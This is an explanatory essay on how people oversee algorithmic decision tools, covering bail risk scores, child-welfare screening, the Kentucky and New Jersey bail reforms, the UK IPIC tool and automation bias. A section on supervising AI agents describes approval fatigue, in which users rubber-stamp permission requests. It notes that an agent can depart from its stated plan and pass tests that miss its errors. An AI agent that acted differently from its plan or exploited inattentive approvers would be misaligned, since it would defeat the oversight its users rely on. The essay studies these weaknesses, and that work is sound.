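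The detentions also look odd, because misconduct among the defendants judges released was 15.9%, higher than the 14.7% estimated for all defendants. Taken at face value, this means the detained defendants would have had a lower rate of misconduct than those released. But the difference is only a little larger than the standard error, so it is better evidence that the judges were poor at identifying risky defendants than that they systematically detained the safer ones.

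The 90% figure changes little when the researchers use other methods. When they extended the line only as far as the most lenient judge and made the assumption most favourable to the judges about everyone else, they still found at least 87% doing worse. Weighting each kind of misconduct by its cost to society gave 91%. A harder objection is that some judges may have had aims other than preventing misconduct. A judge who thinks a defendant deserves a few nights in jail will look like a bad forecaster. Angelova and colleagues answer that the law forbids her to act on that view. That is a fair basis for judging how well she does her job, but it doesn't show that she misread the risk.

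The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm about equally often, at similar points on the risk scale and for defendants with similar recorded characteristics. Experience, sex, race, political party and having a law degree did not predict which judges did better, but former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. The groups seem to have differed in how they used facts that the algorithm did not have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and defendants' finances, while the weaker judges said they gave more to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which a defendant on release had been arrested for serious violence, with no detectable drop in misconduct.

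Judges' good and bad performance persisted over time, so it was not just luck. Yet the researchers warn that their estimates for individual judges are generally too imprecise to identify reliably who is good and who is bad, even though the judges averaged about 600 cases each. A chief judge would therefore know that most overrides did harm, but would struggle to tell which judges to hold to account.

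The result may not apply to every kind of overseer. These judges usually decided from the report before the hearing. The hearing generally lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked the defendant no questions, so they had little chance to learn anything the algorithm's designers had left out.

### Which judge, and which defendant

Other American studies also find that a defendant's fate depends heavily on the judge. *What Happens When Judges Follow the Recommendations of Pretrial Detention Risk Assessment*, a RAND study by Anwar, Engberg and colleagues (2024), found that 15% of judges followed release recommendations less than 40% of the time, while 22% followed them more than 70% of the time. A judge's area, age and previous occupation explained some of this variation, but half of it was unrelated to anything the researchers observed about the judges.

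The judges who most often followed the tool released more than three times as many defendants as those who followed it least, and their defendants were no more likely to reoffend. This fits the evidence on bail overrides, because the stricter judges should have prevented some crime if they had been detaining the right people. Racial disparities in detention were smaller among the judges who followed the tool more.

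Goh, Rempel and Weill (2025) looked at race in more detail in *Alignment with New York City's Pretrial Release Assessment*, using 251,917 cases from 2021 to 2023. The city's tool, which estimates whether people will come back to court, recommended release without conditions at similar rates for Black people (87%), Hispanic people (88%) and white people (85%). Judges followed that advice in 83% of misdemeanour cases but only 30% of violent felony cases. In the latter, they followed it for 43% of white people, 32% of Hispanic people and 26% of Black people.

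Part of the 17-point gap between Black and white people comes from double counting. Judges were less likely to follow the advice for people with a criminal record or no stable address, although the tool had already taken both into account. When Goh and colleagues adjusted for these and other differences between cases, the gap fell to 9 points. The remaining gap could reflect bias or something missing from the data, such as what the prosecutor asked for. The 8 points that the adjustment removed may still be unfair. If Black defendants are more likely to lack a stable address and judges count that against them twice, the result is a racial disparity even if no judge thinks about race.

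It is less certain that the judges were wrong to detain so many people. Goh and colleagues point out that 90% of those whom the tool recommended for release attended every court date, but this figure covers only people whom judges released. It doesn't show how the detained people would have behaved, which is the same gap that Angelova and colleagues had to fill. New York's law also requires judges to consider some factors that the tool leaves out. Since 2022 these have included a history of using or possessing firearms and whether the alleged offence caused serious harm, so a judge who disregards the tool in a shooting case may be following the statute.

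Goh and colleagues could not tell how often, if at all, the judges considered the tool. Judges would probably release most people charged with a misdemeanour even without it, so an agreement rate of 83% could be largely coincidence. Local habits also seem to matter a great deal. For nonviolent felonies, judges in the Bronx followed recommendations to release 72% of the time, compared with 39% to 43% in Manhattan, Queens and Staten Island.

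### Catching errors in Allegheny County

The best evidence in favour of human overrides comes from a child-protection hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. Hotline workers take calls about possible abuse or neglect and decide whether to send an investigator to the family. In August 2016 the county gave them the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which uses public records on the family to produce a score from 1 to 20, reflecting the chance that a child will be removed from home or referred again. If the predicted risk of removal is very high, the tool labels the case a "mandatory" investigation, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval to close it.

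A software fault then made some database queries return zeros instead of real information, so workers saw scores that were too low or too high. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared the workers' decisions with both the wrong and the corrected versions, an experiment that would have been unethical to set up on purpose.

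The workers' decisions fitted the correct scores better than they fitted the scores on their screens. Among cases with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families whose score should have been higher, but only about 30% of the others. They did less well when the displayed score was too high, except at the very top of the scale. Overall, they investigated 66% of the cases labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled that way by mistake. They closed the remaining third of the "mandatory" cases even though this required a supervisor's approval.

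A correct score in this study is the one the model should have displayed, and even that score could be wrong about the family. As a second check, De-Arteaga and colleagues looked at which families were later offered services. In the same 11-to-15 band, investigators offered services to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the others. This is encouraging, though it covers only the families that workers chose to investigate.

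These workers probably did so much better than the bail judges because they had more information. They spoke to the caller, and they could look up the original records, which were still right when the score was wrong. They had also learned to do the job before the tool arrived, an advantage that may be lost as staff are replaced. *Heterogeneity in Algorithm-Assisted Decision-Making* (2022), a study of child-abuse hotline screening, reports that less-experienced workers' decisions matched the scores more closely than did the decisions of senior colleagues who had worked without the tool. Newer workers may be trusting the score too much, or the veterans too little, but a newcomer who has never had to judge a case from the records alone seems less likely to notice when the score is wrong.

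The evidence on race looks contradictory at first. De-Arteaga and colleagues found no significant change in racial disparities after the county introduced the tool. In *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*, Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022) concluded that workers' decisions were less racially unequal than the algorithm's would have been. According to GroupLens' summary of that research (2022), one worker had looked at criminal records only for signs that the parents abused drugs, reasoning that a prison term ten years ago had "nothing to do with what's going on today". But Rittenhouse, in a study accepted for publication in May 2026, found that introducing the tool had itself narrowed the gaps between Black and white children in both investigations and removals from home.

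Most of this disagreement comes from the choice of comparison. Cheng and colleagues compare workers who have the tool with the tool alone, while Rittenhouse compares them with workers who don't have it. Both can be right if workers and tool together treat Black and white families more equally than either would alone. *Better Together?* (2025) offers some support from a field experiment in child protection, in which giving workers access to a risk score reduced racial disparities in investigations among low-risk children, perhaps because a low score corrected a stereotype. In New York, however, judges' departures from the tool's advice widened a racial gap that was almost absent from the advice itself. Whether overrides narrow racial gaps therefore depends on the overseers and the information they have.

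### When overseers agree

All of these overseers overrode their algorithms often, but overrides are rare in some other systems. Prisons in Catalonia, Spain, use a system called RisCanvi to score prisoners' risk of violence and reoffending, and officials there have said that staff depart from its result in about 3% of cases. In the Polish system that sorted job seekers into three categories, the official figure was below 1%.

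Such low override rates may well reflect automation bias. Psychologists distinguish errors of omission, in which a person misses a problem because the system did not flag it, from errors of commission, in which the person acts on a wrong output despite evidence against it. Time pressure and complicated tasks can make both worse. But Polish advisers also had managers who discouraged changes, and someone who follows a score to stay out of trouble may not believe it. A low override rate would also be reasonable if the system were nearly always right.

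An experiment can separate these explanations because the researchers know when the system is wrong. *A human in the loop is not a control* (Neely, 2026) describes a randomised study published in *npj Digital Medicine* in November 2026. The researchers gave 48 physicians an AI system that helped them classify heart sounds, then lowered its reliability from 90% to 60%, 50% and zero. The physicians' accuracy fell from about 81% to about 58%. Only six physicians (12.5%) volunteered that the system had got worse, and 37.5% said so when the researchers asked directly.

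Neely's conclusion that the physicians could not reliably override the AI is true but slightly harsh. In the last round the AI was always wrong, so every correct answer was an override, and the physicians must have rejected its advice more than half the time. More worryingly, most of them did so without concluding that anything was wrong with the AI. They corrected it case by case and reported nothing, so a hospital that relied on its doctors to report faults would have kept using it.

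Some of the physicians had to form their own opinion before they saw the AI's answer, a common suggestion for reducing automation bias. This didn't help, and in the last round they were right 52% of the time, compared with 65% for those who saw the AI's answer first. With so few participants, the result is weak evidence that the technique does harm, but it is a reason not to assume that the technique works. The study was also a laboratory test of a single skill, 38% of the participants were still in training, and real systems seldom fail so abruptly.

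The review *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes physicians who reject an algorithm's correct advice because it conflicts with their first impression and accept wrong advice because it fits. When a doctor accepts a wrong diagnosis, it is therefore hard to tell whether she deferred to the algorithm or made the same mistake herself and took its answer as confirmation.

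People also respond to signs of agreement that don't indicate whether the algorithm is right. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (Mishra, Holstein and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 240 participants assessed used-car prices with help from an AI system that examined photographs and written specifications. Some participants could see whether the assessments from the two sources matched. Seeing a match led people to follow the advice more often, although the system was right 75% of the time whether the assessments matched or not. Seeing a conflict did not change what people decided. A deployer that shows staff more of a system's workings so that they will question it more could therefore lead them to follow it more often.

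Judges may agree with an algorithm for reasons unrelated to its accuracy. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024), in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High*, found that bail judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote, then returned to normal shortly afterwards. Misconduct hardly changed, so the extra agreement seems to have protected the judges more than the public.

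### Approving an agent's next step

Agreement is even harder to interpret when the overseer has to give it dozens of times an hour. AI agents carry out tasks in many steps, such as editing files, running programs or making purchases, and many stop to ask the user's permission along the way. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, argue that these requests produce "approval fatigue", in which people keep approving requests but stop paying attention to them.

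The benefits officer has one score and one file to check, but someone supervising an agent may have to follow its plan, the tools it chooses, the instructions it gives them and the results, all arriving faster than anyone can read. People cope by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite research on experienced software developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. Neither shortcut is reliable, because an agent can depart from its plan and tests catch only the errors someone thought to test for.

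Overseers may not improve with practice. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge argued that as machines take over more of a job, their operators lose the skills they need when the machines fail. She called this an irony of automation. Mitchell and colleagues think that AI agents have the same effect on their users. They also warn that if developers train later systems on users' responses, careless approvals could lead those systems to treat the approved actions as acceptable.

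Some of the evidence in this position paper comes from developers describing their own boredom and from early studies of other uses of AI, such as essay writing. This evidence makes the argument plausible but doesn't show how many harmful actions tired users let through. The problem for accountability is easier to establish. A log with two hundred approvals records the user's consent to every step. If one of those steps deletes a company's customer records, a manager can point to the exact moment when the user agreed, but the log doesn't show whether the user understood the request. Asking for a reason each time would make the fatigue worse.

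### What an override rate can show

Suppose two benefits officers each handle 1,000 scored requests, and following the score would lead to the wrong decision in 100 of them. Each officer overrides 100 scores.

| | First officer | Second officer |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong scores overridden | 80 | 10 |
| Correct scores overridden | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong scores followed | 20 | 90 |
| Wrong decisions in total | 40 | 180 |
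| Override rate | 10% | 10% |

The first officer has removed more than half of the software's mistakes, while the second has added so many of his own that claimants would have been better off without him. Yet both override the software equally often, just as the good and bad bail judges had similar override rates.

If the deployer knows roughly how often the software is wrong, the override rate does limit how many errors officers could have corrected and how many of their overrides could have been right. Each override can correct at most one error, so if 10% of the scores are wrong and officers override 1% of them, at least nine tenths of the errors get through. Advisers in the Polish system must have left some mistakes in place unless the software put fewer than one job seeker in a hundred in the wrong category, which would be remarkable. If 10% of the scores are wrong and officers override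 30%, at least two thirds of their overrides are mistakes. Within these limits, the rate gives very little information about whether officers overrode the right scores.

Comparing overseers can also reveal that they apply different standards. If two overseers receive a similar mix of cases and one overrides the algorithm five times as often, claimants with similar files are getting different answers. A manager then has good reason to ask questions, but she can't tell from the comparison which overseer is right.

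The records behind these findings often miss some overrides. Riley (2024), in *Overriding (In)justice*, interviewed 74 people involved in pretrial work in the United States, most of them in Virginia, where pretrial officers prepare risk scores for the courts. An officer who formally overrides the tool's recommendation must give the court a written justification. But officers also described informal ways of changing the result. For example, the score depends partly on whether the defendant works at least twenty hours a week. One officer said he didn't care whether the person had tax papers for the job, because he thought the question was really about having a structured life. That is a sensible reading of the rule, but a stricter colleague could give the same defendant a different score. The judge would see only the total, and nobody would count the officer's choice as an override.

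A manager can tell the two officers in the table apart only if she knows which scores were wrong. A software fault made that possible in Allegheny County, and the researchers arranged it in the heart-sound study. A deployer can also arrange it by planting errors like those in the Spanish supervision agency's test mode, and Neely recommends that executives measure how many their reviewers catch. Even if an officer caught every planted error, a claimant would still not know why that officer refused her.

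## What happens when only those who depart from the algorithm must explain themselves?

The simplest way to find out why overseers ignore an algorithm is to make them give a reason whenever they do. Some legislatures and public bodies require this but don't require a reason from overseers who follow the algorithm. This appeals to offices where staff usually follow the software, because it produces a few explanations of unusual cases instead of many explanations of routine ones. But it also makes disagreeing more work than agreeing, so it may change the decisions as well as document them.

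The most detailed evidence comes from a bail reform in Kentucky, although the economist who analysed it was mainly interested in something else.

### Kentucky's new recommendation

After an arrest in Kentucky, a judge sets the terms on which the defendant can go home before trial. A defendant who can't pay the money a judge demands stays in jail. *Who decides?* (McKay, 2025) describes a man arrested in 2018 on drug, traffic and gun charges. The judge set his bail at $7,500, which he could not pay, and he spent 83 days in jail before his trial.

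Judges usually make the first decision by telephone. A pretrial officer, who works for the courts, interviews the defendant, fills in a risk assessment and rings the judge, who decides within a few minutes. In 2011 the assessment had twelve yes-or-no questions, mostly about criminal history. A pending case, for example, added seven points and an earlier misdemeanour conviction two. A total of 0 to 5 meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. The officer could tell the judge the level but not the points. At that stage the tool offered only a prediction, which the judge did not have to consider.

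Kentucky's House Bill 463 took effect on 8 June 2011. The state's jail and prison population had grown sharply over the previous decade, and the legislature wanted to reduce it. The law did not change how defendants' risk was scored, but it required judges to consider the risk level and recommended that they release low- and moderate-risk defendants without demanding money. A judge who still wanted money from one of these defendants had to give a reason. The law made no recommendation about high-risk defendants, so judges could decide whether to demand money from them without giving a reason.

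According to *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* (Albright, 2025), a judge could meet the requirement to give a reason by saying "flight risk" to the officer on the phone. That phrase does little more than contradict the assessment, which had just estimated the risk that the defendant would miss court or be arrested again. It gives no fact that anyone could check, and the officer was hardly in a position to demand a better answer from a judge.

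The recommendation was a large change from existing practice. About 90% of cases fell into the low or moderate levels, but before the reform judges had released defendants without money bail in only 32% of cases. To match what judges were already doing, the legislature would have had to recommend release only for scores below 4. Setting the cutoff at 14 was a policy choice that the predictions could not determine.

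### Two ways of measuring the effect

Albright, an economist at the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, analysed about 131,000 first bail decisions from March 2011 to June 2013, a period in which the scoring method did not change. She excluded certain minor offences because the same law directed police to issue citations for them instead of making arrests, which would have changed the mix of defendants.

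Her first design compares how two groups changed over time, a method called difference-in-differences. Low- and moderate-risk defendants became subject to the recommendation in June 2011, and high-risk defendants did not. Decisions to release without money then rose by about 15 percentage points among low- and moderate-risk defendants, relative to the high-risk group, an increase of about half from their starting rate of 31%. The comparison helps rule out a general rise in leniency that summer, which should have benefited both groups.

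The rate of lenient bail rose by between 10 and 20 percentage points at every score from 0 to 13. The relative increase was largest near the top of that range. Defendants who scored 13 had received lenient bail 18% of the time, and their rate rose by 10 percentage points. The rate for those who scored 0 rose by almost 15 percentage points, from 60%.

High-risk defendants differ from the others in many ways, so Albright's second design compares only cases close to the cut-off. Defendants with 13 points are much like those with 14, but only those with 13 got the recommendation. After the reform, defendants just below the line were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get lenient bail. Part of this gap had other causes. Judges heard different risk labels, "moderate" below the line and "high" above it, and defendants just above the line were more likely to have a felony conviction. Both differences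 existed before the reform, when the gap was 6.5 percentage points. Subtracting the old gap from the new one leaves 6.2 percentage points, an increase of roughly 40% relative to the 16% rate of lenient bail among defendants with 14 points.

Because the reform made judges consider the risk level, some of them may have been hearing it for the first time, which could explain part of the change. To estimate how many, Albright looks at the line between low and moderate risk, where the label changes but the recommendation does not. Crossing that line changed the rate of lenient bail by 7.9 points before the reform and 9.9 points after it. If the label had the same effect whenever a judge heard it, judges must have been hearing it in about 80% of cases before the reform (7.9 divided by 9.9). Allowing for the other 20% lowers the estimated effect of the recommendation to between 4.6 and 6.2 points,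 which is a 30% to 40% increase in lenient bail for cases near the cut-off.

The 80% figure is rough because Albright had less than three months of data from before the reform, so she adds a simpler check on people arrested for misdemeanours who had none of the tool's risk factors. Judges would have learned almost nothing from the label "low risk" in these cases, but lenient bail also rose by about 15 points for this group.

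### Blame and cover

Albright thinks the recommendation changed judges' decisions, even though it told them nothing new about the defendant, because it changed who would take the blame. Kentucky's judges are elected, and the public can see the mistake when a judge releases someone who then commits a crime. But nobody can prove that a jailed defendant would have behaved well if released. Albright told McKay that after the reform, "some of the blame for a lenient choice may go to the legislature".

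She sets this out in a small model. Suppose *p* is the chance that a defendant will commit misconduct if he goes home without paying, and *m* is the damage to the judge's reputation if he does. Suppose *q* is the chance that he will stay in jail if the judge demands money, and *d* is what jailing him costs the judge. The judge demands money when

*qd* < *pm*

If a recommendation only repeats what the judge already knows about risk, *p* and her decision stay the same. If it protects her from blame, *m* falls and she requires money bail less often. Judges did become more lenient, so Albright concludes that the results fit the second explanation.

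Her supporting examples come from outside Kentucky. Judges in New York City often said in court that they were releasing people only because the law forced them to. In Milwaukee, people called for a district attorney's removal after a defendant who got low bail despite a contrary risk assessment went on to kill. The theory also fits the finding by Angelova and colleagues that judges facing re-election are more likely to follow recommendations to detain just before the vote.

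Some judges may value protection from blame more than others do. In an earlier version of the paper, Albright (2024) found that the reform raised the rate of lenient bail by 17.5 percentage points for white defendants but only 9.4 points for Black defendants. Before the reform, Black and white defendants with low or moderate scores received similar decisions. Afterwards, the white defendants were about 10 points more likely to get lenient bail, and the gap appeared even between defendants with identical scores.

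Most of this racial gap came from differences between judges. In more than half of Kentucky's counties, fewer than one defendant in twenty is Black, and judges there responded more strongly to the recommendation. When Albright accounted for each judge's response to the reform, the gap shrank by about three quarters and was no longer statistically significant. She suggests that a recommendation gives judges less political protection in racially mixed areas. But the link between a judge's response and the race of the judge's defendants was no longer statistically significant once she accounted for whether the county was rural, so something else about larger places may explain it. She left the racial analysis out of the main text of the 2025 version.

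The judges' stated reasons might have helped to settle this. If judges called Black defendants a flight risk more often than white defendants with the same score, a court administrator could have asked them why. Kentucky made its judges explain themselves, but Albright could not examine the explanations because the records of 131,000 decisions do not include what judges and officers discussed on the phone.

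### Was it the recommendation or the duty to explain?

The duty to give a reason offers another explanation for the Kentucky results. Suppose *k* is the cost to the judge of giving one, including the bother and the chance that somebody will hold it against her. She now demands money from a low- or moderate-risk defendant only when

*qd* + *k* < *pm*

Raising *k* has the same effect on the judge's decision as lowering *m*. Kentucky did both on the same day and for the same defendants, so Albright's designs cannot separate their effects. Neither the recommendation nor the duty to give reasons applied to high-risk defendants, her comparison group. At the cut-off, a judge had to give a reason for demanding money from someone with 13 points but not from someone with 14. The check on defendants without risk factors doesn't help either, because the duty covered them too.

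Albright's adjustment removes the effect of hearing the risk level more often, but not the effect of having to explain a departure. Her estimate of 30% to 40% is therefore best read as the combined effect of the recommendation and the duty to explain. This matters little for her main conclusion, that an algorithm can change decisions without improving anyone's predictions, but it matters more to a deployer that plans to adopt one without the other.

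Most of the effect probably came from the recommendation rather than the duty to explain departures from it, because saying two words in a telephone call that is already under way takes a judge almost no time. But saying them means admitting to a colleague that she is going against the legislature's advice, which may be uncomfortable. A state could test which matters more by issuing its recommendations first and adding the duty a year later, or by introducing the duty in randomly chosen courts.

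Later events in Kentucky suggest that neither the cover nor the duty had a lasting effect on judges. *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), by the legal scholar and economist Megan Stevenson, studied the same reform using data on more than a million criminal cases. It found a marked change in how judges set bail but only a small increase in releases before trial. Both can be true because some people released without paying after the reform would previously have found the money. The changes then faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and crime before trial also rose somewhat.

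Judges returned to their old habits even though they still had to give reasons for departing from the recommendation. A judge who has said "flight risk" a hundred times without consequence has probably stopped noticing that she is giving a reason. But the recommendation also remained in place, so the return to old habits is equally hard to reconcile with the theory that the recommendation gave judges lasting protection from blame.

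A brief from the American Constitution Society (2018) compares Kentucky's bail reform with Virginia's sentencing tool, whose recommendations judges could decline without explanation. It concludes that both had "little to no impact" on incarceration rates and that judges varied enormously in how closely they followed the recommendations. Kentucky's token requirement that judges explain departures evidently did not make them behave alike. Sentencing and bail differ too much for the comparison to show what a more demanding requirement would do.

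### Written reasons in New Jersey

Under a New Jersey law that took effect in January 2017 and largely replaced money bail, a tool gives each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, one for the risk of missing court and one for the risk of new criminal activity. A separate set of rules combines the scores with the charge to produce a recommendation. A section of the New Jersey Revised Statutes, *Notification to eligible defendant by court, conditions of release* (2021), requires a judge whose order is "contrary to a recommendation" to explain it in the document that authorises release.

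On its own, this duty is one-sided, because the section does not require a judge to explain an order that follows the recommendation. But another section of the same law requires written findings and reasons for every order of pretrial detention, so a judge who follows a recommendation to detain must still explain the detention. Only a judge who follows a recommendation to release can agree with the tool without writing anything.

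The Supreme Court of New Jersey soon enforced the duty in *State v. Baker* (2017), where a trial judge had departed from a recommendation to detain without explaining why in writing. The court sent the case back for a written explanation and kept control of the appeal in the meantime. The justices did not say that the judge was wrong to release the defendant, which they had little basis to decide without the judge's reasons.

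An explanation can also meet the requirement to give one without serving its purpose. In *State of New Jersey v. C.W.* (2017), the Appellate Division of the state's Superior Court considered the case of a 20-year-old man charged with attempting to sexually assault a child. His scores were only 1 and 2, partly because the tool does not count juvenile records, and his included a finding of attempted sexual assault. The recommendation was against release, but the trial judge released him to home detention with electronic monitoring.

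The appeal court ordered the judge to put his reasons in writing, and he did so two days later. He summarised the arguments, repeated that prosecutors had not proved the need for detention, and referred to the low scores. He did not mention the tool's recommendation or explain why he had departed from it, although he had in effect relied on the tool's prediction.

The form may have confused the judge, because it advised against release but then listed conditions to impose "if released". He could have thought he was following the second half. The appeal court held that judges must consider a recommendation but need not follow it. It sent the case back for reconsideration, partly because of gaps in the evidence about the man's record.

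*Baker* and *C.W.* show that a court can demand a better explanation, which Kentucky's pretrial officers could not do. *State v. Jonathan Mercedes* (2018) shows what a court can do when it gets one. Prosecutors had charged Mercedes with shooting another driver and, in a separate case, with possessing heroin. The tool recommended against release in both cases, and the trial judge explained at length why he disagreed. Among other things, he thought the second set of scores was too high because the tool had counted the shooting charge as already pending when the drug offence took place.

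The Supreme Court of New Jersey reviewed each of the judge's reasons. It agreed that the shooting charge should not have counted as pending, but disagreed that this depended on whether Mercedes knew about the charge. It found that the judge had been wrong to treat two drug convictions as one, had apparently given too little weight to nine missed court dates, and should not have discounted the drug evidence because of doubts about an informant. The justices could not tell how far these errors had affected the result, so they sent the case back. If the judge had explained the release with only a stock phrase, as judges can explain a detention with "flight risk", the justices would have had almost nothing to correct.

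The same judgment also requires more of judges who agree with the tool. It dealt with a second defendant, Hassan Travis, who had the lowest possible score on both scales. The recommendation was still against release, because the rules produced that result for anyone charged with first-degree robbery. A court rule appeared to let judges detain a defendant on such a recommendation alone. The Supreme Court rewrote the rule so that a recommendation based only on the type of charge can no longer justify detention by itself, except for murder and crimes that carry a life sentence, where the statute already presumes detention.

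The effect of a duty like New Jersey's also depends on who enforces it. Defendants have a right to appeal against detention, while prosecutors need the court's permission to appeal against release. Yet in *Baker*, *C.W.* and *Mercedes*, prosecutors challenged releases that judges had ordered against a recommendation to detain. A judge who expects a prosecutor to search her explanation for mistakes has a stronger motive to follow a recommendation to detain than Kentucky's judges had to follow the recommendations they received.

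It is unclear how often requiring reasons only for departures changes decisions. In 2017, New Jersey judges ruled on 14,016 detention requests from prosecutors and refused 42.6% of them, but those figures do not show how many of the refusals departed from the tool's recommendation.

Kentucky and New Jersey together suggest a trade-off between making departures reviewable and discouraging them. A reason that takes no effort to give is of little use to anyone reviewing the decision, but requiring one detailed enough for a court to scrutinize gives a cautious judge more cause to follow the algorithm.

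### One click to accept

The UK Home Office requires immigration enforcement staff to explain themselves only when they reject its software's recommendations. The tool, Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), recommends which case or action they should consider next. The campaign group Privacy International obtained manuals and impact assessments for it in 2024, after a long freedom of information dispute. That November, *The Guardian* reported that an official who rejects a recommendation must tick boxes and write an explanation, while one who accepts it clicks one button and confirms that other Home Office records are up to date.

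The Home Office describes IPIC as a rules-based workflow tool that makes its work more efficient. It says that a caseworker considers every recommendation individually and on its merits, and that a person remains responsible for each decision. The department declined to comment when the newspaper asked whether the tool's design encouraged staff to accept its recommendations.

A person whose file reaches the top of the pile faces enforcement sooner than one whose file stays at the bottom, though the department can fairly say that choosing the next file to open is not the same as deporting someone. The effect of having to explain departures also depends on what the software recommends. In Kentucky, a judge in a hurry could avoid giving a reason by releasing a low-risk defendant, whereas a caseworker in a hurry can avoid it by following IPIC's recommendation to act against a migrant.

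In August 2025 Privacy International complained to the Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data protection regulator, about IPIC and a second Home Office tool, which is used in reviewing electronic tagging. The organisation argues that the Home Office's use of both tools breaks data protection law and has asked the regulator to investigate.

Such a complaint partly concerns whether staff are meaningfully involved in decisions. IPIC's design makes this hard to establish, because the doubt is about cases where a caseworker clicked "accept", and the Home Office has no explanation of those to show the regulator. It could still measure how long staff spend on each case and how often they open the file, but neither figure would show what a caseworker thought about a particular migrant.

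### An experiment on the cost of disagreeing

Neither the Home Office documents nor the American cases show what would have happened without the duty. An experiment can, because researchers can impose the extra work on only some people. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) did this with 2,784 people recruited online in the United States.

Each participant looked at ten tables of greenhouse gas emissions from company reports. A figure above each table, supposedly extracted by an AI system, gave the emissions of a particular type in a particular year, and the participant had to decide whether it was correct. The researchers had chosen the figures, so they knew which were wrong. Everyone could accept a figure with one click. Half the participants could reject it just as easily, while the other half also had to find the correct value in the table and type it in.

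The researchers also randomly varied two other things, which made eight groups. For some participants the first three figures were all correct, and for others they were all wrong. Some were told that the most accurate tenth would earn a 75 pence bonus. Neither change made a meaningful difference. Beck and colleagues measured performance on the last seven tables, four with a wrong figure and three with a correct one.

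Participants who had to type a correction accepted more of the AI's errors, as the researchers had predicted, but they also rejected fewer correct figures. The two effects roughly cancelled out. Accuracy was 68% with the requirement and 66% without it, and the difference disappeared when the researchers controlled for participants' characteristics and the time they took.

The requirement made people more likely to agree with the algorithm, but about equally accurate. The paper's abstract emphasises the errors they accepted, so a reader could easily conclude that the requirement made them worse at the task. Beck and colleagues describe the tendency to avoid work by overlooking errors as weak. The task took only ten screens, though, and they point out that the burden might be greater for people who do it all day.

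The requirement may have worked in two ways. Some participants presumably noticed an error but let it pass because correcting it was a nuisance, which would explain the additional errors. Others may have thought the AI was wrong, looked for the right number, and found that the AI's figure was correct. That would explain why fewer correct figures were rejected.

This second effect may not carry over to offices that ask for reasons. Participants had to find the correct emissions figure before they could type it, but a judge can say "flight risk" without checking anything. If stock phrases are enough, a duty to explain would discourage some overrides without making the overseer look at the evidence again. Asking for a specific fact, such as the date of a new lease, would be closer to the experiment.

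The findings also call for caution because the participants were not experts, nobody's liberty or income depended on their answers, and every question had a correct answer that they could find on the screen. They caught 82% of errors in which the AI had apparently misread a digit, but only 31% of those that required them to understand the definitions in the instructions. Much of an official's work is closer to understanding definitions than to checking digits. Beck and colleagues leave it to future research to determine whether loan officers would behave similarly if rejecting an AI system's advice required extra paperwork.

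They do suggest that, for tasks like theirs, one group of people should flag errors and another should correct them, so that nobody creates work for themselves by disagreeing. An office could do the same for some corrections, such as updating a claimant's records after an override. It would not work for giving reasons, because a colleague can only guess why the officer made the decision.

### Which overrides disappear?

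The benefits officer from earlier shows how a small amount of extra work could lead to the pattern in the experiment. Suppose he thinks there is a probability *w* that following the score would be a mistake. Let a wrongful override cost him 1 unit, in blame or in conscience. Wrongly following the score costs him *a*, and writing a reason for an override costs *k*. He should expect to lose *aw* if he follows the score and (1 − *w*) + *k* if he overrides it. He therefore overrides when

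*w* > (1 + *k*) / (1 + *a*)

If an overseer considers wrongly following a score as bad as wrongly overriding it, and he need not give reasons, he overrides whenever he thinks the score is more likely wrong than right. Suppose his office then requires a written reason only for overrides, and he finds writing one a tenth as burdensome as making a mistake. He now overrides only when he is at least 55% sure the score is wrong, so he drops the overrides he was 50% to 55% sure about. If he judges his own certainty well, those would have been right only slightly more than half the time. He therefore lets through more of the software's errors, makes fewer of his own, and ends up about as accurate as before.

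The duty to explain departures does more harm when following the algorithm shields the overseer from blame. Suppose people would blame him half as much for following a wrong score as for a wrong override. He would have to be 67% sure that the score was wrong before overriding it without the duty, and 73% sure with it. He would therefore refuse some claimants even though he believes the software has probably got them wrong. If the blame for following a wrong score is no greater than the bother of writing a reason, he will never override, even when he is certain the score is wrong.

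A wrongful refusal might leave a claimant unable to pay her rent, but that affects an officer's decision whether to depart from the algorithm only so far as he cares about her or expects to answer for the result. A busy officer may therefore weigh ten minutes of typing against a mistake he will never hear about. Reasons that are hard to put into words also take more effort to write down, so well-founded unease about a file may be among the first things an experienced officer stops acting on.

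Fewer overrides would be an improvement if overseers are too confident in themselves. Angelova and colleagues found that most bail judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. A duty to explain overrides might have reduced misconduct by defendants by discouraging these judges' weaker overrides, but it would have discouraged the better judges from overriding too. The duty's effect on accuracy therefore depends on which overseers and which algorithm it applies to, and whether it is justified depends on more than accuracy.

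### A lopsided file

A one-sided duty also draws even more of managers' attention to overrides. An officer who has paid fifty claimants despite their high scores has written fifty explanations, and a manager who audits them will find some that seem weak. A colleague who has refused everyone with a high score has written none, so the manager has nothing to question him about. Other staff will notice which of the two is questioned, and writing a reason will seem riskier to all of them.

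The override rate also becomes harder to interpret. If it falls from 10% to 6% in the year after the office introduces the duty, the software may have improved, or staff may have learned to trust it or stopped making careless overrides. They may also be letting through errors they would once have corrected, because accepting the score takes one click. The manager can't tell which from the reasons on file, because officers don't have to give reasons when they accept a score.

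## Does having to answer for a decision make people use algorithms better?

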